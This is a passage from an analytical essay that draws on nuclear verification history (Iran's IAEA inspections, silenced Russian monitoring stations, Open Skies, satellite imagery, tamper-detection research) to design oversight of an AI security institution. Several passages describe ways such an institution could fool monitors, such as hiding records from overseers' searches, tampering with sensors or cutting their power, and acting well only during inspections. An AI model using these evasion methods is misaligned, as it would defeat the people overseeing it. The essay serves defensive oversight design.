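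The most worrying gap concerns uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors should normally check such material every month but have been unable to since the bombing. They have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, but the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

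The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was Iran's legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran says the attacks and continuing American threats make normal inspections impossible. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quoted a statement in which Iran added that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use what inspectors learned to plan further attacks.

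The United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in June 2026. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said it gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to let them in, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that in August the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an agreed protocol for wartime inspections.

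On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant later that month, but Grossi told the board in November that they had inspected nothing else in the past quarter. On 29 November, Eslami repeated that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami also called the suspension a wartime security measure and said Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors to all its sites, as before the war.

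A host's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence that it is hiding a violation when compliant hosts also have reason to refuse. Suppose again that the chance of a violation is 10% beforehand. If 2% of compliant hosts and 60% of violators refuse inspectors, a refusal raises that chance to 77%. But a host that has been bombed, and fears that inspectors' findings will guide the next bombs, has a reason to refuse even if it is complying. If half of compliant hosts and 80% of violators would refuse in that position, a refusal raises the chance only to 15%.

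These figures are invented, but they show why an agreement should treat refusal itself as a violation. Otherwise, overseers have to argue about why the host refused, even though the uranium stays unaccounted for whatever the reason. The IAEA's board took roughly this approach in June 2026, when it found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to provide access and information. Iran denies any breach.

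The finding has had few consequences for Iran so far. After a similar referral in 2006, the Security Council imposed a series of sanctions. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any sanctions. The UN had already reimposed its earlier sanctions in 2025, so it had less left to threaten. The United States can still threaten force, but this gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors away.

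Iraq, North Korea and Iran were all legally required to admit inspectors, but in practice access depended on each government continuing to consent, unless refusal carried a penalty it was unwilling to accept. The penalty also has to be hard for the host's allies to block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Iran's allies could not veto their return. Founders of an AI institution could copy this by making its authority to use force lapse 30 days after it refused an inspection, unless the overseers voted to renew it. But an automatic penalty may not be enough. The sanctions did return, and Iran still hasn't admitted inspectors to the bombed sites.

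### Searching a secret agency's own systems

Overseers of intelligence agencies need access to databases more than to buildings. The American court that supervised the NSA's phone records programme relied on what the government told it. Some European countries let oversight bodies search the agencies' systems themselves. Dutch law requires the country's two intelligence services to give their review committee, the CTIVD, direct access to their data. Norway's EOS Committee, which parliament appoints, and Denmark's Intelligence Oversight Board also run their own searches.

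In a report, an agency answers the questions it expected or chose, in its own words. An inspector with direct access can decide what to ask, pull a random sample of cases and compare one set of records with another. For example, matching every phone number under surveillance with the decision that authorized it would have exposed the NSA's alert list. The agency also can't make the results look better in advance if it doesn't know which records the inspector will open.

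A search covers only the systems that the overseers know about and can reach. An agency could keep sensitive material on a separate network, on paper or in a foreign partner's database, or never record it. Some material is also officially exempt from searches. Norway's committee has no access to a category called "particularly sensitive information", which includes the identities of the military intelligence service's human sources. There are good reasons to protect those people, but the service can then decide which records the overseers cannot search.

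Denmark's board also needed an insider, despite having direct access. In August 2020, the board announced that the military intelligence service had withheld "key and crucial information" from it and other authorities. The board had learned this from material that one or more whistleblowers provided in 2019. A commission of inquiry cleared the service of the main criticisms in December 2021, but its full report is secret, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Still, the board's announcement implies that its own searches hadn't found the material, even though it had been supervising the service for years.

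If an AI institution ran the database that overseers searched, it could recognise their account and leave certain records out of their results, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Overseers could test for this by having outsiders create records that a complete search should find, such as complaints from people who had agreed to help. They could also copy the whole database and search it on their own computers. Neither method would reveal records that the institution had never put in the database.

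### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

Companies that build advanced AI mostly face weaker checks than these. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Companies that grant deeper access usually do so through private contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They therefore have some of the control that Iraq had over inspections in the 1980s.

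Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company as well as particular AI systems. At level 4, the highest, auditors can rule out "materially significant deception" by the company.

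Brundage and colleagues judge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They call for research and early trials to make these levels possible, and for many more qualified auditors. Ruling out deception is hard because auditors would presumably need to know that the model they tested was the one in use, that the company's logs were complete, and that no undisclosed model was running on other chips. These are all questions of completeness, which the IAEA also found hardest to establish. Some of the people who wrote the report work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from greater demand for audits, which makes their admission that the best audits are not yet feasible more credible.

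The report also covers the auditors' own incentives. It proposes that they disclose financial ties to the companies, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It urges research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A separate body, like the one that oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

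One suggestion is to have an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share with auditors. This would protect trade secrets, but it could weaken the audit, because a company that chose or ran the system would also control the interpretation. Auditors could reduce this risk by supplying the system themselves and checking a random sample of its summaries against the originals on the company's premises.

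Other proposals would station government evaluators, or auditors from an international body, inside AI companies, much as inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk. They could watch a model change during training, notice when a test had been postponed and talk to engineers over lunch. A company would also find it harder to get away with behaving well only on inspection days.

One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The commission employs them and has traditionally moved them after at most seven years at one plant, partly to keep them objective. Evaluators at an AI company would face similar pressures, since they would depend on its staff for explanations and computer accounts, and some might hope to work there later. An international team would be harder for any one government to direct, but companies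 and governments might fear that its members would take secrets home.

Permanent evaluators would still need a legal right to stay. The EU's AI Act comes closer to providing one than a voluntary audit does, though it covers evaluations of models, not a permanent presence. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat is credible because companies generally can't defy the courts. But an AI security institution might have no revenue to lose, and if it also ran the police, the courts might have nobody else to enforce their orders.

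## Who should own the sensors and hold the data?

Sensors already in place can keep recording after an institution turns inspectors away, but who controls the sensors determines whether overseers see the recordings. "Owning" a sensor can mean controlling any of six things: the device, the land it stands on, its power supply, the communications link, the stored data and the analysis. Whoever controls the land or the power can cut off the evidence without forging anything, by locking a gate or turning off the electricity.

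Different parties can hold the six, as they did in these four arrangements:

| | Test-ban station | IAEA camera in Iran, 2021–22 | Open Skies flight | Commercial satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Host country | IAEA | Either side, after joint certification | Company |
| Land | Host country | Iran | Observed country's airspace | None needed |
| Power | Host country | Iran | Whoever supplies the aircraft | Company |
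| Link | Partly the host country | None out of Iran | None (the crew carry the recordings) | Company |
| Stored data | Vienna centre and member states | Iran, under IAEA seal | Both sides, and any member that buys a copy | Company |
| Analysis | Vienna centre and member states | Nobody, unless Iran released the data | Each member for itself | Buyer |

### Stations that fell silent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. But its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already has a monitoring network. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* puts the network at about 300 stations, which detect the waves and airborne particles that nuclear tests produce. The host countries own and operate the stations, and the data goes to the CTBTO, which shares it with the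 members.

A station signs its data digitally by using a secret key to compute a code from each batch of readings. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the readings came from that station and that nobody has changed them. This protects against forgery, but it doesn't stop a host from withholding the data.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. Outside analysts concluded that a small reactor built to power a cruise missile had probably blown up. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reported that the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days later. Two more, in Siberia, stopped after 13 August, and DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) put the total at five. The CTBTO paid for the stations, but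 Russia's Defence Ministry ran them, and it had also run the missile test, as Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out.

The host had time to act because a station that looks for radioactive particles takes three days to produce a result. It draws air through a filter for a day, waits another day for natural radioactivity to fade, and then measures for a third. A government knows about its own accident at once, so it can disconnect a station before the evidence arrives.

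The Russian side gave "communication and network issues" as the explanation, The Fiji Times reported. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) describes a calculation by Pollack's colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other. Meduza counted seven such stations operating in Russia. As a rough illustration, if each had a 5% chance of breaking down in a given week, the chance of at least five independent breakdowns in the same week would be about 1 in 166,000.

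But this rules out only coincidence. If the stations shared a network that failed one week in 200, a network failure would be more than 800 times as likely as five separate breakdowns. The dates are better evidence against the Russian explanation, because a single network fault would probably have cut off the stations at the same time, not days apart.

Even if Russia did silence the stations, it probably wasn't hiding a nuclear test. Pollack suggests it may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to stop foreigners from working out the engine's design. Overseers of an AI institution should expect the same ambiguity, since an institution might cut off a sensor to protect a secret unrelated to its limits.

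The Defence Ministry also couldn't keep all the data from getting out. Stations elsewhere in the network had recorded the blast, and Russia's own weather service later published a list of radioactive isotopes it had detected in a nearby city, which confirmed that nuclear fission was involved. By 20 August, two of the silent stations were transmitting again, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019).

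### Cameras that recorded for nobody

Inspectors can't measure everything on every visit, so they rely on "continuity of knowledge". Suppose they count the parts in a storeroom, seal the door and leave a camera running. If the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps when they return, they can keep using the old count. If there is a gap, they can count again, but the new count covers only what is there now.

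Until February 2021, the IAEA had this kind of knowledge about much of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes enrichment monitors that sent readings as they took them and electronic seals that transmitted their status to inspectors at the sites. Iran then stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a compromise, the IAEA's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran. IranWire reported that Iran would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions by then, and erase them otherwise.

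Iran didn't carry out this threat when the three months ended, and the cameras ran for another year. But the IAEA owned devices whose output it couldn't see. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, the agency reported in September 2021 that since June it hadn't been able to determine whether Iran was still keeping to the arrangement.

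Some recordings from a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts were already gone. An apparent act of sabotage damaged the workshop in June 2021, and Iran took down the four IAEA cameras there. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed and its storage medium was missing, according to Bloomberg (2021). Iran allowed new cameras in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. Iran also set up a new centrifuge-parts workshop at Esfahan, and Crisis Group quotes the agency as saying that without the recordings it could not confirm whether production there had begun.

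In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of the 27 cameras the IAEA had installed for the nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. The equipment wasn't reinstalled in that time, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their parts and will not be able to restore it.

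The agency has also been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium since the bombing of June 2025, but that problem may be easier to fix. Inspectors verified most of the stock shortly before the attacks, so if they find it, they can weigh it and compare the result with their last figure. They have no such figure for the centrifuge parts Iran made while nobody was recording.

The same would be true of an institution's drones. If a factory can make ten a day and its camera is off for 30 days, overseers may have to allow for 300 extra drones, which is more than half of a 500-drone limit. Switching the camera back on stops this number from growing but doesn't reduce it.

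### Flights that both sides shared

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air, and President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The resulting Open Skies Treaty came into force in 2002 and grew to 34 members, which made more than 1,500 observation flights over one another's territory.

The members shared control of nearly every step. All of them could take part in certifying an aircraft and its cameras, which could show objects down to about 30 cm across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Officers from the observed country flew on board, and their government could insist on supplying the aircraft. Both sides kept a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. As a result, neither side could easily alter an image undetected, and small countries without satellites could see the evidence for themselves.

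The flights still needed the observed country's permission to enter its airspace. The observing country gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and at least 24 hours' notice of its route, which left enough time to move a vehicle under a roof. Russia also limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, kept them away from part of its border with Georgia, and refused to allow one over a military exercise in 2019.

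The United States cited these restrictions when it left the treaty in November 2020, and accused Russia of using the images to choose targets. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to the United States. It didn't get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. Sharing the images had made the evidence hard to dispute, but it also gave members a reason to leave once they no longer trusted everyone who could see them.

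### Satellites for hire

Commercial satellites need no permission to fly over a country, and anyone can buy and publish the pictures. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day. The watched party can't cut off the satellites' power or seize their recordings, but the government that licenses the company has more influence.

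American satellite licences have allowed the government to order companies to withhold images since the 1990s, a power known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

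In 2026, a request from the US government was enough to get a satellite imaging company to withhold pictures indefinitely. On 6 March, a week into the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and the area to include Iran. On 4 April it made the hold indefinite, after the US government had asked all satellite imaging companies to withhold pictures of the region, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor, a competitor, also restricted access, though it told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

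*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reports that Planet restored its Middle East images in July. By November, the administration was pressing companies again, according to New York Times findings described in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). In early December, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that companies were limiting images of the region, and that American officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using such images to target US bases.

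That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't justify an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem. He guessed that the longer restriction had more to do with embarrassing discoveries, such as when images helped show that the United States had probably bombed an Iranian school. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' images, and Iran had other sources.

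Journalists managed partly because those other sources existed. The Washington Post took images that Iran had released of damaged American bases and compared them with older Planet pictures and coarser ones from a European public satellite. It identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Pictures from an interested party can therefore be useful if they can be checked against somebody else's.

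The IAEA was in a similar position. Since June 2025, it has followed events at Iran's bombed sites mainly through commercial satellite images and other public information. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that in February 2026 those images showed regular activity at enrichment sites, which inspectors couldn't explain. The American request came five weeks later. Planet still released some pictures case by case, which may have helped the IAEA. But the agency depended partly on companies under the authority of a government that had bombed the sites.

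An AI security institution could make the same request, also arguing that pictures of its depots would help attackers. Overseers who buy images should therefore use suppliers in several countries, including at least one where the institution and its allies have little influence.

### Inspections from orbit

In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose using satellites for some of the work that inspectors did under New START. With ordinary national technical means, the watched country only has to avoid interfering with the other side's sensors. Under their "cooperative technical means", it would also help those sensors observe it.

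To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting country would choose the silo and a time when its satellite passes overhead, and the host would open the door. To count warheads, the host would take off the missile's nose cover and leave the contents in view. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from space.

Between these checks, radar satellites could look for movement around weapons stores. Comparing signals from two passes can reveal tyre tracks that ordinary photographs miss. The host could make movement easier to detect by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, since a lorry would disturb either. It could also put concrete blocks in front of bunkers, so removing a weapon would require heavy equipment.

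This arrangement divides the six elements well because the inspecting country controls everything except the land. The host never holds the photographs, so it can't edit them. Checks would also disrupt a base less than a visit, so a treaty could allow more of them. Under New START, a host had an hour before it locked down a base for inspection, which was often long enough for Russia to move mobile launchers out.

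But the host still controls what satellites can photograph. It could put an inflatable dummy in a silo or cover a missile to make the silo look empty. Commercial images at 30 cm resolution could not show whether one submarine's tubes held missiles or only protective seals. Morić and Korda think sharper government satellites could settle such questions in good conditions. Satellites also couldn't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy. This matters less for checking a limit, because decoys would only make the count too high. Hidden warheads are a greater problem, and Morić and Korda accept that satellites would miss some movements of a few weapons.

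Morić and Korda argue that full cooperation could give the United States and Russia as much transparency as New START did, though they concede that violations would be harder to detect at first. The claim about transparency seems too optimistic, at least for warheads, since no two countries have tried the system. Morić and Korda also say that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations directly and that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of one. That may be true, but inspections may find few violations because they deter cheating.

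Morić and Korda suggest using commercial images partly so that a country could publish evidence of a violation without revealing what its secret satellites can do. The weakness of relying on these images became clearer five months after publication, when the US government showed how easily it could interrupt the supply. Cooperation can also end as abruptly as inspectors' access, although the inspecting country would still have its own satellites.

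UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a looser approach called demonstrative verification, in which a country voluntarily proves its compliance without a treaty. This is easier to start, but a country that chooses what to show can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Cooperative technical means are more than a display because the other country chooses which silo to see and when.

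The method would work well for checking limits on an AI institution's machines. Overseers could name a depot, give the institution an hour to roll its drones into the open, and count the numbers painted on their tops. Like other methods that use satellite images, it would be almost useless for checking limits on spying or copying.

### Rules for an institution's sensors

Overseers should receive data as the sensors record it. Iran could withhold the IAEA's recordings because they never left the country, and the missing storage unit at Karaj would have mattered much less if the IAEA had held a copy of its data in Vienna. Live transmission requires network capacity, since a thousand video cameras each sending 4 megabits a second would produce about 43 terabytes a day. Sending a one-megabyte still picture from each camera every minute instead would reduce this to about 1.4 terabytes.

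The loss of secrecy is the larger drawback, because a live picture of every patrol would help anyone planning an attack. The sensors could send encrypted data immediately. A court or other outside body would hold the key and release it after 14 days, or sooner if the overseers had grounds for suspicion. This would stop the institution from destroying the evidence, but the overseers might learn of a violation two weeks late.

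Overseers should treat a sensor's silence as an alarm. Each sensor therefore has to send a signed message at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, since otherwise overseers couldn't tell an uneventful day from a cut cable. The rules should also set how long a gap may last before overseers investigate, so that they can start without first proving what caused it.

Raising an alarm whenever a sensor loses its connection would cause false alarms. If each of 100 sensors loses its connection on 2% of days, overseers will get about two alarms a day and may start ignoring them. If each sensor had a second link that failed just as often but independently, both links would be down on only 0.04% of days, and overseers would get about one alarm every 25 days. The second link would roughly double the cost of communications. Overseers should not simply tolerate some downtime instead, because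 an allowance of 2% would give the institution about seven unobserved days a year at each sensor, possibly on days it chose. An enemy could also cut a cable to make the institution look guilty, so an alarm should lead to a prompt inspection before anyone assumes a violation.

Several owners, preferably with different interests, should hold copies of the data. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Suppose each of three owners has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to suppress the data and a 2% chance of leaking it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three suppress it falls to 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak rises to about 6%.

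Overseers could reduce the risk of leaks by encrypting the data so that reading it requires keys from any two of the three owners. A leak would then need two careless owners, but two reluctant owners could block access. In an example with invented figures, the chance of a leak is about 0.1% and the chance of blocked access is 2.8%. The example assumes that no single government can pressure all three owners, the way the United States pressured its satellite companies.

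Finally, the institution should not supply the sensors' power or network connection. Sensors could run on batteries and solar panels and transmit through someone else's satellite. They would cost more than cameras plugged into the wall, and outside crews would have to visit to maintain them. The IAEA's equipment in Iran needed servicing every three months, so Iran could have ended the monitoring by refusing a visit. An institution that controlled the surrounding area could also jam a radio link, although the overseers would notice that the signal had stopped. If the institution ran the country's electricity grid and telephone network, even equipment on a neighbour's property might depend on the institution.

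Land is the hardest element to remove from the institution's control. Overseers could buy a strip outside the fence and monitor what passes through the gate, and in some places they could keep ownership of the land under the whole depot and lease it to the institution. But a sensor that monitors what happens inside a building has to be where the institution's machines can reach it.

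## How can an instrument be trusted inside the institution's own building?

The overseers fear that the institution will alter a camera or detector inside its building to hide a violation, while the institution fears that the device will collect more than the rules allow, such as patrol routes or informants' names. Arms inspectors and their hosts have long had the same problem with instruments used near nuclear weapons.

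### Two checks that get in each other's way

Authentication is the inspector's check that an instrument and its data are genuine and unaltered. Certification is the host's check that the instrument is safe and reveals no more than the two sides agreed to. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that certification gives the host an excellent opportunity to tamper, because the host may take the instrument apart, possibly without an inspector present.

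Authenticating the instrument can expose the host's confidential data. An inspector who takes the instrument home to look for tampering could also read whatever is still in its memory. But if the host keeps the instrument to prevent this, the host gets another chance to alter it.

New START mostly favoured the host. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send copies 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, though with inspectors present. It also stored the equipment between inspections. Inspectors checked that their neutron detectors responded to a test source, but did little to check whether anyone had changed the software. This was probably acceptable because inspectors mainly used the detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. An instrument that had to recognise a warhead, or count an institution's drones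 for years, would need much stronger authentication.

### Seals, signatures and shared custody

A seal shows whether somebody has opened a box, but doesn't prevent it. Inspectors attach the seal, record its distinguishing features and look for the same features when they return. If the features are easy to copy, the host can break the seal and replace it with a copy. The IAEA therefore uses more sophisticated identifiers in its seals than the serial numbers it uses to track nuclear fuel assemblies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

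A serial number is weak evidence that a server is genuine. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting out replica servers that didn't work but carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment runs and to examine the labels for tampering. Better still, inspectors could switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

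A camera could sign its pictures digitally, as test-ban stations sign their readings, and send them unencrypted so that the host can see everything it sends. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the camera was pointing at a depot instead of a screen showing one. Anyone who extracts the camera's secret key can also sign false pictures, so the signature can be trusted only if the enclosure around the key is secure. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with the first.

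Under shared custody, neither side is left alone with the equipment. Baker and colleagues apply this to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers on which overseers could test an AI company's models without taking the models away. The overseers would supply, guard and operate the computers. The company would control what left the building by blocking radio signals, limiting what the cables could carry and searching people for storage devices as they left. Each side would therefore control what it was most worried about, though either could still bribe the other's guards.

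This could work well for one building that both sides can staff. It would be much harder with hundreds of cameras in an institution's depots, where the institution's machines would have unsupervised access to most of the cameras nearly all the time. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a determined state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, so they looked for a test that would work even after such tampering.

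### Secret test inputs

Programmers find faults in software by feeding it random inputs, a method called fuzz testing. Vavrek and colleagues adapted it to reveal tampering in five steps:

1. The inspectors run the instrument with a long list of random settings and record its responses. They keep the list secret.
2. The host takes the instrument for certification, and may alter it.
3. Both sides make the treaty measurement together.
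4. The host returns the instrument immediately, so that it has no time to undo any changes.
5. The inspectors run the same list again and compare the responses.

This tests the hardware and all the software at once. Checking only the main program's code would miss a change to another file it loads. The list is secret but the design doesn't have to be, so the host can also examine the instrument as closely as it likes.

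Vavrek and colleagues built a gamma-ray detector and attacked it in two ways. In one scenario, the host secretly removes 10% of the nuclear material from a weapon and plants code that adds 10% to the detector's count between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection will take place. Testers used a secret list that included false clock times between 1 and 4 pm, so about a third of the tests triggered the code. Of 100 tests on the altered detector, 38 raised an alarm, compared with none on the unaltered one.

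In the other scenario, the planted code adjusted any unexpected total count towards the expected one. The random settings changed the count too, so the code kept adjusting it, and 70 of 100 tests raised an alarm. The researchers had to double the alarm threshold for this experiment, probably because the detector's readings drifted. Even so, the unaltered detector set off a false alarm on its first test.

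The results are promising, but the researchers designed both attacks themselves, and the tests covered the conditions that triggered them. If the planted code had been active for only one minute in the three hours, testing at 100 random clock times would have had about a 43% chance of catching it. A host could also write code that acts only when the detector is measuring weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The researchers tested with radioactive caesium, which would never have triggered such code, just as laboratory tests never revealed Volkswagen's emissions on the road. They suggest testing with uranium or plutonium instead, though that would be harder to do.

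To test a camera that counts an institution's drones, overseers could fly their own drone past it on random days. But the institution would also see the drone, so it could let the camera count correctly until the test was over.

### Information barriers

A detailed radiation measurement can identify a nuclear warhead but may also reveal how to build one. An information barrier takes this measurement inside a closed box and releases only an agreed result, such as a green light for "genuine" or a red one for "fake". This protects the host's secrets, but the inspector has to trust the box. If the host has altered it so that the light is always green, the inspector learns nothing from a green light. Testing the box with secret inputs may not help much, because these boxes typically release only one to six bits, which gives inspectors little to compare.

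Opening the box may not reveal a hidden function either, because modern chips contain millions of components too small for X-ray images to show. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues therefore built an information barrier with no digital chips or software (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). It has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size. Either side could X-ray them, test them or cut them open. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal that could contain secrets.

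The instrument fires short pulses of neutrons through an object. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. Uranium-235, which matters for weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons of one energy that arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The instrument's circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds and, for comparison, between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium has no such effect. It blocks all the others. Inspectors see only the two counts, and the ratio of the first to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that inspectors can compare two objects without working out how much uranium either contains.

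In the team's test, highly enriched uranium stood in for a genuine warhead part and gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. Depleted uranium stood in for a fake and gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team used data only from the two days when the neutron source was steady, because its output varied by more than 15% on another day.

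Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tested the instrument on fakes that contain the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave open how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables around the circuit. Inspectors compare each object with a "golden copy", a warhead or part that both sides accept as genuine, so if the golden copy is a fake, matching fakes will pass. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking the golden copy from a deployed weapon that they choose at random.

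Overseers could use an instrument almost as simple to count vehicles at a depot gate. They could also get a yes-or-no answer on whether secret patrol routes stayed inside a permitted zone, but that would probably require a computer, and they would again face the problem of authenticating tiny components.

### Destroying copies at random

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) proposed a method for checking equipment, and Kowitt and colleagues recommend it. The inspector supplies *n* identical copies of an instrument. The host chooses all but two at random, takes them apart and looks for hidden functions. The two sides then use the remaining two copies interchangeably.

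Ten copies form 45 possible pairs. If the inspector has altered two copies, the chance that the host spares exactly those two is 1 in 45, or about 2.2%. For *n* copies, the chance is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. A single altered copy is much more likely to survive, because it only has to be one of the last two, which has a chance of 2/*n*.

| Copies supplied | Two altered copies both survive | A single altered copy survives |
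|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.08% | 4% |

Kowitt and colleagues give the smaller figure as the limit on undetected substitution. That is right only if comparing an altered copy with a genuine one would reveal the alteration. If one of the last two copies gave false readings, the two sides would notice when they compared them. But a copy that measured correctly while secretly storing the data would give the same readings as the genuine one, so the host would face the 20% risk. To guard against that kind of spying, the host would do better to destroy nine copies and use only the last, which would halve the risk to 10%.

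The calculation also assumes that the host finds every alteration in the copies it destroys. If an alteration is too small to find, the inspector can put it in all ten copies. Random selection therefore works best with simple equipment like the 500-part circuit.

As described, this method protects the host. The inspector supplies the copies and the host destroys them, so the inspector can't be sure the host hasn't altered the last two. Reversing the roles would protect the inspector. Vavrek and colleagues mention that both sides could destroy unused copies after a measurement. An AI institution would be the host, so the method could persuade it to accept the overseers' cameras. The overseers would still need to remove some of the installed cameras at random and take them apart.

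### Recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre

Much of an AI institution's conduct would happen inside computers. Some AI chips already have security features that could help record what they run, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these are secure enough. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Owners often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices outside the chips. Network taps would log the data passing through cables, and analogue sensors would measure physical quantities such as electric current.

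To reassure the operator, Baker and colleagues suggest that everyone use the same simple, published designs. The operator could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and limit what they can transmit. The overseers could use suppliers they trust and put the devices in enclosures that show tampering.

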